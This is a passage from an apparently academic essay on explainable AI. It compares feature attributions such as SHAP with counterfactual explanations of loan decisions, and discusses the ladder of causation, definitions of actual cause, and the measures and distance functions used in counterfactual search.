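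*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead of individual ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check reliably whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. A counterfactual explanation comes from the same kind of direct check, so it can't be wrong about what the model returns for the altered input it describes. But it covers only that input, so a person who knows that an income of 4 would be enough still doesn't know what happens at 3.5.

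### Helpful advice and stable advice

People often want explanations to be robust, meaning that a small change in the input changes the explanation only slightly. Otherwise two nearly identical applicants could get completely different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the features. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach an input with a good enough result, the attribution points towards one. They prove that for some models no method can be both robust and recourse sensitive.

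Their running example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the background is much lighter or much darker than the person. Suppose the user can change the background enough to get from the middle of the brightness range to either side, but not from one side to the other. If the background is fairly dark, only darkening it will work, so the attribution has to be negative. If it is fairly light, the attribution has to be positive. A robust attribution can't jump from negative to positive, so for some picture in between it must be zero, which gives the user no advice even though either lightening or darkening the background would work.

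This result also covers counterfactual explanations, since the difference between the altered input and the original is a direction. The closest counterfactual always gives workable advice when the person can reach it, so it cannot be robust. Near the middle, two almost identical pictures get opposite recommendations. Integrated Gradients is always robust but sometimes unhelpful. Fokkema and colleagues think that helping the person should come first, which favours counterfactuals. They also suggest listing all the directions that work instead of choosing one.

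Some models avoid this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues proved that the closest counterfactual is both robust and recourse sensitive if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. The lender's formula satisfies this condition, but most neural networks don't.

### Reasons that don't help

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, lenders typically comply by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues tested how often such a list, with up to four features, includes one that the applicant could change, by itself, to get the loan. These are their results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants:

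| Dataset | One change could win approval | SHAP lists such a feature | LIME lists such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

For home equity credit, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations listed no feature that would have won approval if changed alone. Often this was because no such feature existed. Of the refused applicants, 36.8% needed to change at least two features, and 22.2% could not have won approval by any change open to them. Among the 41% who needed to change only one feature, SHAP listed one that would have been enough in about 55% of cases and LIME in about 18%.

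SHAP's complete failure on the German data is partly due to the 27 of 36 features that nobody can change. When Cheon and colleagues restricted SHAP to the other nine, it listed a helpful feature for 34.9% of refused applicants, still less than half of what was possible.

They propose replacing these scores with a responsiveness score, which is the proportion of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In their example, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The method gives each feature a number, so it counts as a feature attribution, but every number comes from checking counterfactuals about the model. This suggests that the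 problem with SHAP in this setting is what its numbers measure, not that it produces numbers.

Cheon and colleagues also found cases that should worry supporters of counterfactual explanations. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Reducing this to 66% would have led to approval, but reducing it to 55% would not. If the lender had recommended 66%, an applicant who went below that could have been refused again.

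A reason for a refusal also may not need to be something the applicant can change. If a lender refused somebody mainly because of their age, age was the reason, and the applicant might want to know this in order to complain. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that feature attributions identify the principal reasons for an outcome and counterfactual explanations don't.

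### Which rung attributions are on

None of this evidence depends on the ladder of causation. The argument from the ladder also needs the premise that feature attributions answer only lower-rung questions. Moraffah and colleagues put SHAP mainly on the bottom rung, association. Whether they are right depends on how one fills in the "absent" features when calculating Shapley values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare two ways of averaging over the features that an attribution treats as unknown. The conditional method uses the values those features take in cases that share the known features. The marginal method uses their values in the whole population, whatever the known features are. The paper's example is a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. The second input doesn't affect the output, but in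 the data it always equals the first, and 0 and 1 are equally common.

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and each method divides that 1/2 between the inputs. With the conditional method, knowing only the second input is enough to infer the first, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Each input therefore gets 1/4, including the one the model ignores. With the marginal method, knowing the second input doesn't change the expected output, so the first input gets the full 1/2.

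Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal method is the right one because it corresponds to an intervention. If $T$ is the set of known features and $\bar{T}$ the rest, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the corresponding facts in the world, so one can set some inputs by hand and leave the others to vary as usual. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional method, but used the marginal one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. On Janzing and colleagues' account, the approximation was better than the theory, and researchers who tried to "improve" SHAP by making it more faithful to the definition were making it worse.

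SHAP as people commonly compute it is therefore at least on the second rung with respect to the model. With a single baseline case, it seems no lower than an ordinary counterfactual explanation. One of the four inputs used to calculate our applicant's Shapley values had an income of 4 and her own savings of 2, the same input that her counterfactual explanation describes. Both explanations use the model's score for that input, but the Shapley calculation combines it with the scores for the other three. So the premise that attributions answer only lower-rung questions fails for single-baseline SHAP, unless a counterfactual explanation does more than report what the model returns for an altered input.

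Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, nevertheless call most existing explanation tools associational, including Shapley values. They focus on how the inputs affect each other in the world. Suppose that one YouTube channel copies all its videos from another, and a model predicts revenue from the videos. Anyone who knows about the copying would give all the credit to the original channel, though splitting it may seem fair from the data alone, where the two channels' videos are identical. Janzing and colleagues deliberately set such facts aside, because they want to explain only what the program does with its inputs. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Janzing and colleagues consider counterfactuals about the model, while Gao and Zhao consider counterfactuals about the world.

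Gao and Zhao propose a measure that they call counterfactual explainability. If the inputs $W$ have no effect on each other, the explainability of a set of inputs $S$ is

$$\xi_Y(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Y(W) - Y(W'_S, W_{-S})\bigr)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y(W))}$$

where $W'_S$ is a fresh random draw of the inputs in $S$ and $W_{-S}$ are the other inputs, left as they were. It measures how much the output typically changes when somebody redraws those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If some inputs affect others, one redraws the background factors behind the chosen inputs and lets the effects follow.

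In the loan example, savings equal 0.5 × income + U, so the score of 2 × income + savings equals 2.5 × income + U. If income and U are independent and each has a variance of 1, the explainability of income is 6.25/7.25, or about 86%. If income had no effect on savings and both varied just as much as before, the explainability of income would be 4/5.25, or about 76%. The difference is the credit income gets for its effect on savings.

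This measure describes a model's behaviour across a population, so it would not explain why the lender refused our applicant. When the inputs affect each other, even a correct causal diagram and unlimited data do not generally determine its value without a further assumption, which is the usual weakness of third-rung quantities. But it shows that a list of importance scores can use third-rung information, so the form of an explanation doesn't determine which rung it belongs on.

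### What a counterfactual leaves out

Suppose the lender also deducts half a point from anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from that district with an income of 3 and savings of 3 scores 8.5. Raising her income to the average of 4 would bring her score to 10.5 and get her approved, while removing the deduction would bring it only to 9. By Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition, with average values and no deduction as the reference, the only counterfactual explanation is income, so the district is left out. The Shapley values are −2 for income, 0 for savings and −0.5 for the district. The applicant may not need the district's value to get a loan, but a regulator looking for discrimination would. Fernández-Loría and colleagues criticize attributions for giving weight to features that don't affect the decision, but this can be an auditor's reason for using them.

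Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for a decision to the extent that changing it alone would change the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision however the other features change. They argue that counterfactual methods search for necessary features, whereas LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency, and that a good explanation should cover both.

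One of their examples is a model that outputs yes if 0.45 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ is at least 0.5. When both inputs are 1, LIME and SHAP rank x₁ well above x₂ because it has the larger coefficient. But the total is only 0.55, so lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 would change the output to no. Someone who could change x₂ more easily would want to know this, but would be led by the ranking to focus on x₁.

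Mothilal and colleagues tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on three income and credit datasets. In the German credit data, changing any one of these features alone reversed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing features outside the top three almost always reversed it, but this comparison is uneven because there were 17 of them to work with. The stronger evidence is that, in two of the datasets, the researchers could hold a top feature fixed and still find a counterfactual nearly every time, so the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest did not guarantee the decision either.

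The choice of method can change which features an analyst considers most important. Mothilal and colleagues also studied a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. SHAP gave the most importance to patients' demographics, and LIME to their main complaints. A method that counts how often each feature changes across a varied set of counterfactuals gave the most importance to triage information. Results also differ between counterfactual methods. On the German credit data, importance scores from two counterfactual methods correlated less with each other than one method's scores did with those from LIME and SHAP.

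Albini and colleagues show that counting how often features change is a crude way to rank them. In their example, a model outputs yes if x₁ is present along with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄. A counterfactual removes all four, and also x₅, which has no effect on the output. Each feature changes once, so counting gives each 1/5. Shapley values calculated for the decision, with this counterfactual as the baseline, are 7/12 for x₁, 3/12 for x₂, 1/12 each for x₃ and x₄, and 0 for x₅. These values reflect that restoring x₂ does nothing unless x₁ is restored too.

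Albini and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same scores under certain conditions, including that counterfactuals change as few features as possible. This makes sense because when every change in a counterfactual is needed, restoring any one feature brings back the original decision, so the first feature restored gets all the credit. Each feature is equally likely to be first, so their Shapley values are equal and don't rank them.

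*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) also uses counterfactuals as the baseline for Shapley values, but applies them to the model's score. On three public datasets, the resulting attributions were better than existing ones at guiding people towards useful changes. For our original applicant, the counterfactual with an income of 4 and savings of 2 is the "barely approved" baseline that gave −2 for income and 0 for savings. These numbers show that income accounts for her whole shortfall and is the thing to change. The lender would still have to tell her that the baseline income was £40,000, because she can't convert points into pounds without knowing the formula.

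## Whether counterfactual explanations reach the third rung and identify causes

The argument from the ladder of causation rests on the assumption that counterfactual explanations answer third-rung questions. Like a third-rung question, an applicant's question about what would have got her the loan concerns a case that has already turned out one way. But the third rung ranks above the second because its questions usually take more information to answer, and the usual kind of counterfactual explanation takes no more information than an experiment on the model would.

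### Running the formula again

Taken by itself, the lender's formula has only two inputs, recorded income and recorded savings, and anyone can edit them separately. The three-step procedure starts by inferring the background factors from what happened, but there is nothing to infer here because the file already gives both inputs, an income of 3 and savings of 2. Changing income to 4 gives a score of 10, which is enough for approval. An experimenter who knew nothing about this applicant could get the same score by entering an income of 4 and savings of 2.

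More generally, suppose that a model returns $f(x)$ whenever its complete input is $x$. Then

$$P(y_x \mid x', y') = P(y \mid do(x)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original input $x'$ and output $y'$ do not affect the answer, because a fixed formula always returns the same output for $x$. The second-rung and third-rung questions therefore have the same answer. The first-rung question often does too, since any past applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 would also have scored 10, and the lender could look this up. A formula with no background factors is one of the exceptions that the causal hierarchy theorem allows.

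The argument works only if the model is deterministic and whoever gives the explanation knows the whole input. Suppose an auditor knows that an applicant had an income of 3 and was refused a loan, but doesn't know the applicant's savings. Suppose also that savings of 1, 2 and 5 are equally common at every income. If the auditor changed everyone's recorded income to 4, the scores would be 9, 10 and 13, so the second-rung answer is that two applicants in three would get a loan. But this applicant can't have had savings of 5, which would have given a score of 11 and an approval. The savings must have been 1 or 2, so the chance that an income of 4 would have been enough is only 1/2. The auditor needs the third rung because the refusal gives information about the savings, which are missing from the file. The third rung is also needed if the model draws random numbers and nobody recorded them.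 A lender explaining its own decision rarely lacks this information.

### Changing the file or changing the person

So far, only a number in a file has changed. In the earlier example, where savings = 0.5 × income + U, an income of 3.8 was enough for approval because the applicant's savings rose with it. Entering an income of 3.8 into the lender's formula while leaving savings at 2 gives a score of 9.6, and the lender still rejects the application.

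"With an income of £38,000 you would have got the loan" is therefore false as a claim about the model but, if the savings equation is right, true as a claim about the world. Anyone with access to the formula can check the claim about the model in seconds. The claim about the world is a third-rung claim in the full sense, with all the difficulties Dawid complained about.

Which of the two figures she needs depends on why her recorded income changes. If a clerk typed 3 when her payslips showed a higher figure, correcting the mistake doesn't change her recorded savings, so her true income has to be at least 4 to reverse the decision. If she gets a pay rise and saves some of it, 3.8 is enough. Wachter and colleagues give the first kind of case as a reason for not using a causal model. They want people to use counterfactual explanations to check their data for errors, and it is sensible to treat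 an error in one entry as independent of the others.

Wachter and colleagues' other reason is practical. One of their tests used a database on diabetes among women of Pima heritage, with eight variables including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They thought it would be extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of how such variables affect each other and explain it to a layperson, and that the model might not be relevant. One of their explanations told a woman that the classifier would have given her a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This is a fact about the classifier, and she would be wrong to infer from it that bringing her insulin to that level would change her chance of getting diabetes. They accept that a doctor choosing a treatment might need a proper causal model.

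### Where researchers put counterfactual explanations

Some researchers nevertheless put counterfactuals about the model on the third rung. Karimi includes the question of why a decision would differ if the input had been different. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes the question of whether a model's output on a specific run would have differed with a different prompt.

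Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, put what looks like the same operation on the second rung. They trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then used an image-editing model to gradually darken the animal's fur in a single image, to see when each classifier changed its answer. Both biased classifiers did and the unbiased one didn't, while darkening the background changed none of the answers. Penzel and Denzler call these edits local interventions, and note that the network fully determines how its output responds to them.

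The disagreement is mostly about what the rungs classify. Karimi treats the properties of a particular input as the background variables of a deterministic network, because they stay fixed while the network processes it. On this view, explaining a decision does involve inferring the background, but this only means reading the input. Penzel and Denzler classify counterfactual explanations by the kind of data the explanations need, which is interventional. Both descriptions are defensible, but the form of the question isn't enough to justify the ranking. If counterfactual explanations are better because third-rung answers require more information, an answer that requires only an experiment doesn't have that advantage.

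Causal inference and explainable AI use the word "counterfactual" differently, which adds to the confusion. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses. Researchers in causal inference choose a change and ask how it would affect the outcome, for example whether race affects an applicant's chance of a job interview. Researchers in explainable AI start with a model's decision and look for a change that would alter it, such as adding Python and AI to a rejected résumé. Causal inference researchers usually estimate an average effect over many people, while explainable AI researchers explain one person's result.

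Causal inference relies on averages because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Statisticians call this limit the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is what makes third-rung questions about people so hard. The problem doesn't arise with a model, because one can run it on both the original and the altered résumé and compare the results, with no missing outcome to estimate.

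Shmueli and colleagues also say that causal inference deals with causal relationships, while counterfactual explanations deal with correlations. This is a fair warning about the link between listing Python on a résumé and being good at the job, because a model may have learned that link from a coincidence in its training data. But it is misleading about the link between the résumé and the model's output. Editing the résumé changes the output, so that link is causal by any ordinary standard, and Shmueli and colleagues write that these explanations describe what causes a model to make its prediction.

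### Different backgrounds instead of broken laws

Counterfactuals about the world can take more than one form. Pearl's procedure overrides the equation for a variable and keeps the background factors as they were. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed the reverse in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), keeping all the equations and asking what different background factors would have led to the altered fact.

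Let V stand for whatever determines the applicant's income, such as her qualifications and the local job market, so that income = V. Pearl's procedure sets her income directly to 3.8 and leaves V at 3. As *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains, an intervention affects only what is downstream of it, so her qualifications would have been the same however much she earned. On the backtracking account, she could have earned 3.8 only if V had been 3.8, which means her qualifications or the job market would have been different.

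Since savings are 0.5 × income + U, the score is 2.5V + U, and she needs it to reach 10. Many pairs of V and U would do. One therefore has to say which alternative backgrounds are most plausible, given the actual one. de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe a common choice, which is a probability distribution that favours backgrounds close to the actual one. They also let the analyst restrict which factors may change, and call this the scope. Measuring closeness by the sum of the squared changes in V and U gives the first three rows here:

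| What may differ | V | U | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but V | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Nothing but U | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both V and U | 3.69 | 0.78 | 3.69 | 2.62 |
| Both, but savings must stay at 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The first row is the answer that Pearl's procedure gave, which follows from a general result. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that backtracking counterfactuals include Pearl's kind as a special case if the background factors can be worked out exactly from the observed facts. To get Pearl's answer, one picks the background that produces the same result.

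The last row is the usual counterfactual explanation, read as a claim about the world. For the applicant to earn £10,000 more without saving any more, U would have had to fall from 0.5 to 0, just enough to cancel the extra savings. That could happen if, for instance, the better job were in a city with higher rents. But a lender who tells her she needed an income of £40,000 probably isn't thinking of such a change.

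de Aguas and Jullum think that interventions suit people who want to know what to do, and that backtracking suits people who want a diagnosis, meaning an account of what circumstances would have had to be different. They consider unrestricted backtracking too permissive, because it lets every background factor vary, including ones that have nothing to do with the change in question. Too narrow a scope has the opposite fault, since the outcome one is asking about may become impossible.

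Dawid's objection also applies to backtracking. De Aguas and Jullum point out that observational data do not generally determine how to pair an actual background with an alternative one, so the analyst has to choose a distribution and check how far the answer depends on it. *Transporting the Past* (2026) deals with the harder case where several backgrounds fit the same facts, so the analyst starts with a distribution of possible backgrounds and has to turn it into another. Backtracking counterfactuals use third-rung information, but a refused applicant cannot check the choices behind them.

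### Whether an instance is enough

An explanation on a low rung could still identify what caused a decision. Judging whether it does requires a definition of a cause, and much of the literature uses the philosopher James Woodward's. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. By this definition, income and savings both caused our applicant's refusal, since raising either far enough would have reversed it.

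Woodward's theory of explanation also requires a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y, along with the actual value of X. White and Garcez (2021) apply this theory to machine learning in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. They argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both a causal equation and counterfactual instances, meaning altered inputs that the model would have treated differently.

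White and Garcez give the example of a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got a loan with $35,000. This counterfactual doesn't show which features matter most, how the output varies with each of them, or how they interact. His salary might have had no effect until it reached $35,000, or $34,000 might have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and Garcez ask us to imagine physicists who listed such counterfactuals instead of looking for the governing equations. They also object that Wachter and colleagues took their form of explanation from a condition on knowledge, proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, without arguing that it suits explanations.

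An equation isn't enough by itself to explain an event either. An older theory held that we explain an event by deriving it from general laws. But we can derive that John Jones won't get pregnant from the fact that he takes birth control pills and the law that men who take them don't get pregnant, even though the pills have nothing to do with it. Woodward's theory doesn't count this as an explanation, because Jones still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

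White and Garcez's own method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour near the case, much as LIME does, and reports counterfactuals alongside it. In one example, a network gave a person a 26% chance of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's estimate to 57%, whereas CLEAR's equation predicted 61%. CLEAR reports this error so that users can see how far to trust the equation.

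Wachter and colleagues can fairly reply that they deliberately gave the least information that could alter a decision. The counterfactual instance is also exactly right about the case it describes, while the equation in the CLEAR example is off by four percentage points. White and Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may only want to know which features had the most impact.

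I would not go as far as White and Garcez's title, since a counterfactual instance can fully answer a narrow question. But they are right that it leaves most of a model's behaviour unknown. Their remedy is to add a local equation, whose coefficients are a feature attribution. If this remedy is correct, a good explanation needs both counterfactuals and feature attributions, which is awkward for anyone who ranks the first above the second.

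### Some causes, but not all of them

Chou and colleagues made a broader complaint in a 2022 review, which Baron (2023) takes as the starting point for *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*. According to Baron, they held that explanations of AI systems have to provide causal understanding, and that it was unclear whether counterfactual explanations do. Researchers had borrowed formal tools from Pearl and Lewis but had not systematically checked their explanations against an account of causation. Without such a check, a user might mistake a spurious correlation for a cause.

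The worry is reasonable, because a counterfactual can be true without describing a cause. Baron's example is that if you hadn't written an "a", you wouldn't have written "party". Writing the "a" is part of writing the word, so it doesn't cause you to write the word.

Baron answers the complaint by checking explanations against Woodward's definition. If an explanation shows that changing one feature and leaving the rest alone changes the decision, that feature meets the definition. The correlation behind it may well be spurious in the world, but the feature still affects the classifier's decision. For example, the classifier of religious messages relied on the words "Posting" and "Host", so an explanation that listed them would be correct about the classifier. Baron distinguishes this causal understanding from understanding how features such as income and postcode affect each other in society,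 and from knowing what a person can change.

Many counterfactual explanations change several features at once. Baron treats these features as a single compound variable, which meets Woodward's definition of a cause, and calls each feature "part of a cause". Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some genuine causal information.

This guarantee depends on a slightly too loose definition of a cause. Suppose an explanation raises our applicant's income to 4 and also changes her phone number, which the lender's formula ignores. If income and phone number form one compound variable, intervening on it reverses the refusal, so the phone number counts as part of a cause. Real methods can make this sort of mistake. One counterfactual in the previous section removed a feature that had no effect on the output. Baron needs to add that no smaller group of features would have reversed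 the refusal. Without that condition, the explanation would still contain a cause, but the user couldn't assume that everything in it was part of one.

Baron's main criticism is that counterfactual explanations don't reliably identify all the causes. Suppose changing either of two features would reverse a decision, but one of the changes is smaller. A method that reports only the closest counterfactual will omit the other feature, even though it is also a cause by Woodward's definition. Baron imagines an applicant called Alex, who suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. The bank has built its measure of distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change in income, savings or debt. Race will therefore never appear in the explanation, even if it caused the refusal. Rules that permit only feasible changes have much the same effect without any bad intent,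 because they exclude protected characteristics.

Wachter and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in their own results. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and entrance exam scores, and asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. The explanations changed both race and exam score for the two black students but only exam score for the three white students, though the same network had made all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was generally a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual decisions.

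That is sound advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help Alex, who wants to know about his own case. Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of practical changes and one of all the causes, found by intervening on every feature and every group of features. The second list could be a searchable database, so nobody would have to read it all. With 20 features there are over a million possible groups, most of which can take many combinations of values, and Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible.

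### Two grounds for one refusal

Sometimes no single feature passes Woodward's test. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has defaulted on a loan in the past five years, and our applicant has. Her score of 8 and her default are now each enough for a refusal. The lender would still refuse her if her income rose to 4, because of the default, or if the default disappeared, because of the score. Neither fact passes the lawyers' "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without it, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to the refusal.

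Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed a definition of an actual cause that deals with such cases, which philosophers call overdetermination. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, use a modified version with three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both really occurred.
2. The outcome would have been different had the proposed cause been different, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
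3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

Neither the low income nor the default meets the second condition alone, but together they do. Since both are needed, the pair also meets the third condition and is therefore the cause of the refusal. The third condition also excludes the phone number, because income and the default meet the second condition without it.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' minimal sets give the same result. Replacing her income with the average of 4 and removing the default gets her approved, but neither change is enough alone, so the explanation is the pair. The two definitions can still differ in some cases. By the Halpern–Pearl definition, low savings and the default together are another cause, because savings of 4 would have been enough once the default was gone. Average savings are only 3, so a method that uses average values misses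 this cause.

Liu and colleagues work with abstract argumentation, a formal system in which arguments attack one another and rules determine which ones to accept. In their example of overdetermination, an argument is accepted despite an attack because two other arguments each defeat the attacker. Rejecting only one of these defenders doesn't change this, but rejecting both does. They prove that, in this system, their definition of actual cause includes every but-for cause. They also prove that an accepted argument that has attackers but attacks nothing always has an actual cause other than itself, though it may have no such but-for cause.

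A rival method based on Lewis's closest worlds produced no explanation in this example, because the rules allowed only one way to sort the arguments, leaving no other world to compare. The theorems are about arguments rather than classifiers, but the loan refusal has the same structure, and the same test resolves it.

Holding other variables at their actual values matters when one fact produces the outcome before another can. Suppose the lender's program looks for a default first and, if it finds one, refuses the applicant immediately without calculating a score. It makes the same decisions as a program that always runs both checks, so no experiment on its inputs and outputs could tell the two apart. For both programs, a counterfactual explanation would be that the applicant needed a higher income and no default.

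The Halpern–Pearl definition does distinguish the two programs. In the program that stops early, the score check never ran, so it never failed. If we remove the default while holding that fact fixed, she is not refused. The default therefore passes the test alone, and her low income is not part of the cause. In the program that runs both checks, the score check did fail. If we remove the default while holding that failure fixed, she is refused anyway, so the cause is still the default and low income together.

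Finding this out requires looking at the steps inside the program, which counterfactual explanations are usually designed to avoid. The applicant may not care, because she needs to fix both problems either way. But if the first check had been for her race instead of a default, a court might care a great deal that the program never checked her income.

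## What makes a counterfactual useful

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and still be useless. Our applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2. They would have got the loan with an income of 6 and savings of −2, because 2 × 6 − 2 = 10, but nobody can have negative savings. Researchers have proposed further requirements to rule out such explanations. The table gives six common ones, the usual way to measure each, and an explanation for our applicant that fails it.

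| Requirement | Usual measure | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: the decision really changes | Share of the returned inputs that get the other decision, counting duplicates once | Income 3.9, which scores only 9.8 |
| Proximity: the change is small | Distance from the original input | Income 50 |
| Sparsity: few features change | Share of features left as they were | Income 3.8 and savings 2.4, when income alone would do |
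| Plausibility: the altered input could really occur | Density of real cases around it, or distance to the nearest one | Income 6 and savings −2 |
| Actionability: the person can make the change | Whether it belongs to a list of possible changes, and at what cost | Income 4, if her employer has frozen her pay |
| Diversity: several explanations differ from each other | Average distance between pairs of them | Income 4 with savings 2, and income 3.99 with savings 2.02 |

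The measures of validity, proximity, sparsity and diversity come from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019). Researchers agree less about how to measure plausibility and actionability, which depend on facts about the world or the person that the model doesn't contain.

### Choosing a distance

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a minimisation problem. If $x$ is the original input, $f$ the model and $y'$ the output the person wanted, one looks for the input $x'$ that solves

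$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second is the distance from the original input. The weight λ sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. In practice, one picks a value of λ, finds the best $x'$, and repeats with larger values until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose we measure distance by adding up the changes in income and savings, and the target is a score of 10. With λ = 1, the best input has an income of 3.875 and a score of 9.75, so the lender would still refuse the loan. Closing the last quarter of a point would add more to the distance than it would remove from the penalty for missing the target. With λ = 10, the income is 3.9875 and the score is 9.975. No finite λ reaches 10 exactly, so a lender using this method would have to aim slightly above the threshold.

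The same software that trains a neural network can do this search by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the input instead. The search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

For the distance, they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

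where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To calculate it, take the median value of the feature, work out how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those gaps. If five people have incomes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 20, the median is 4, the gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 16, and the MAD is 1. The standard deviation would be about 6.7, mostly because of one rich person. Dividing by the MAD makes it cheap to change features that vary a lot between people.

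Adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, favours sparse explanations. In the loan example without scaling, minimising the sum of squares while reaching a score of 10 gives an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4. (These happen to be the same figures that Pearl's three-step procedure gave.) Squaring penalises one large change more than two small ones, so the change is spread across both features. Minimising the sum of the sizes puts the whole change into income, which raises the score fastest.

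Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters by trying three on their law-school example. Each explanation describes what would have given a student an average prediction. Each cell below gives a previous grade average, on a scale that normally ends at 4, followed by an entrance exam score.

| Student | Actual values | Squares, unscaled | Squares, scaled by standard deviation | Plain sizes, scaled by MAD |
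|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The unscaled distance counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam mark, so it mostly changes grades, and two of the resulting grades are −1.6 and 8.4. The MAD version leaves everyone's grades alone and changes their exam scores instead. With all three distances, the explanations for students 3 and 4, the two black students, also change their race to white.

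All three sets of explanations describe the same network, and an applicant with a grade average of 8.4 would get an average prediction from it. But whether student 5 hears that the problem was grades or the exam depends on the distance function.

The weighted distance still allows impossible values. In their first attempt, Wachter and colleagues got race values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The weighting also fails for any feature on which more than half of people have the same value, because the MAD is then 0 and the formula divides by it.

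### Returning several explanations

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's method, called DiCE, searches for $k$ counterfactuals together and rewards them for being different from each other. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

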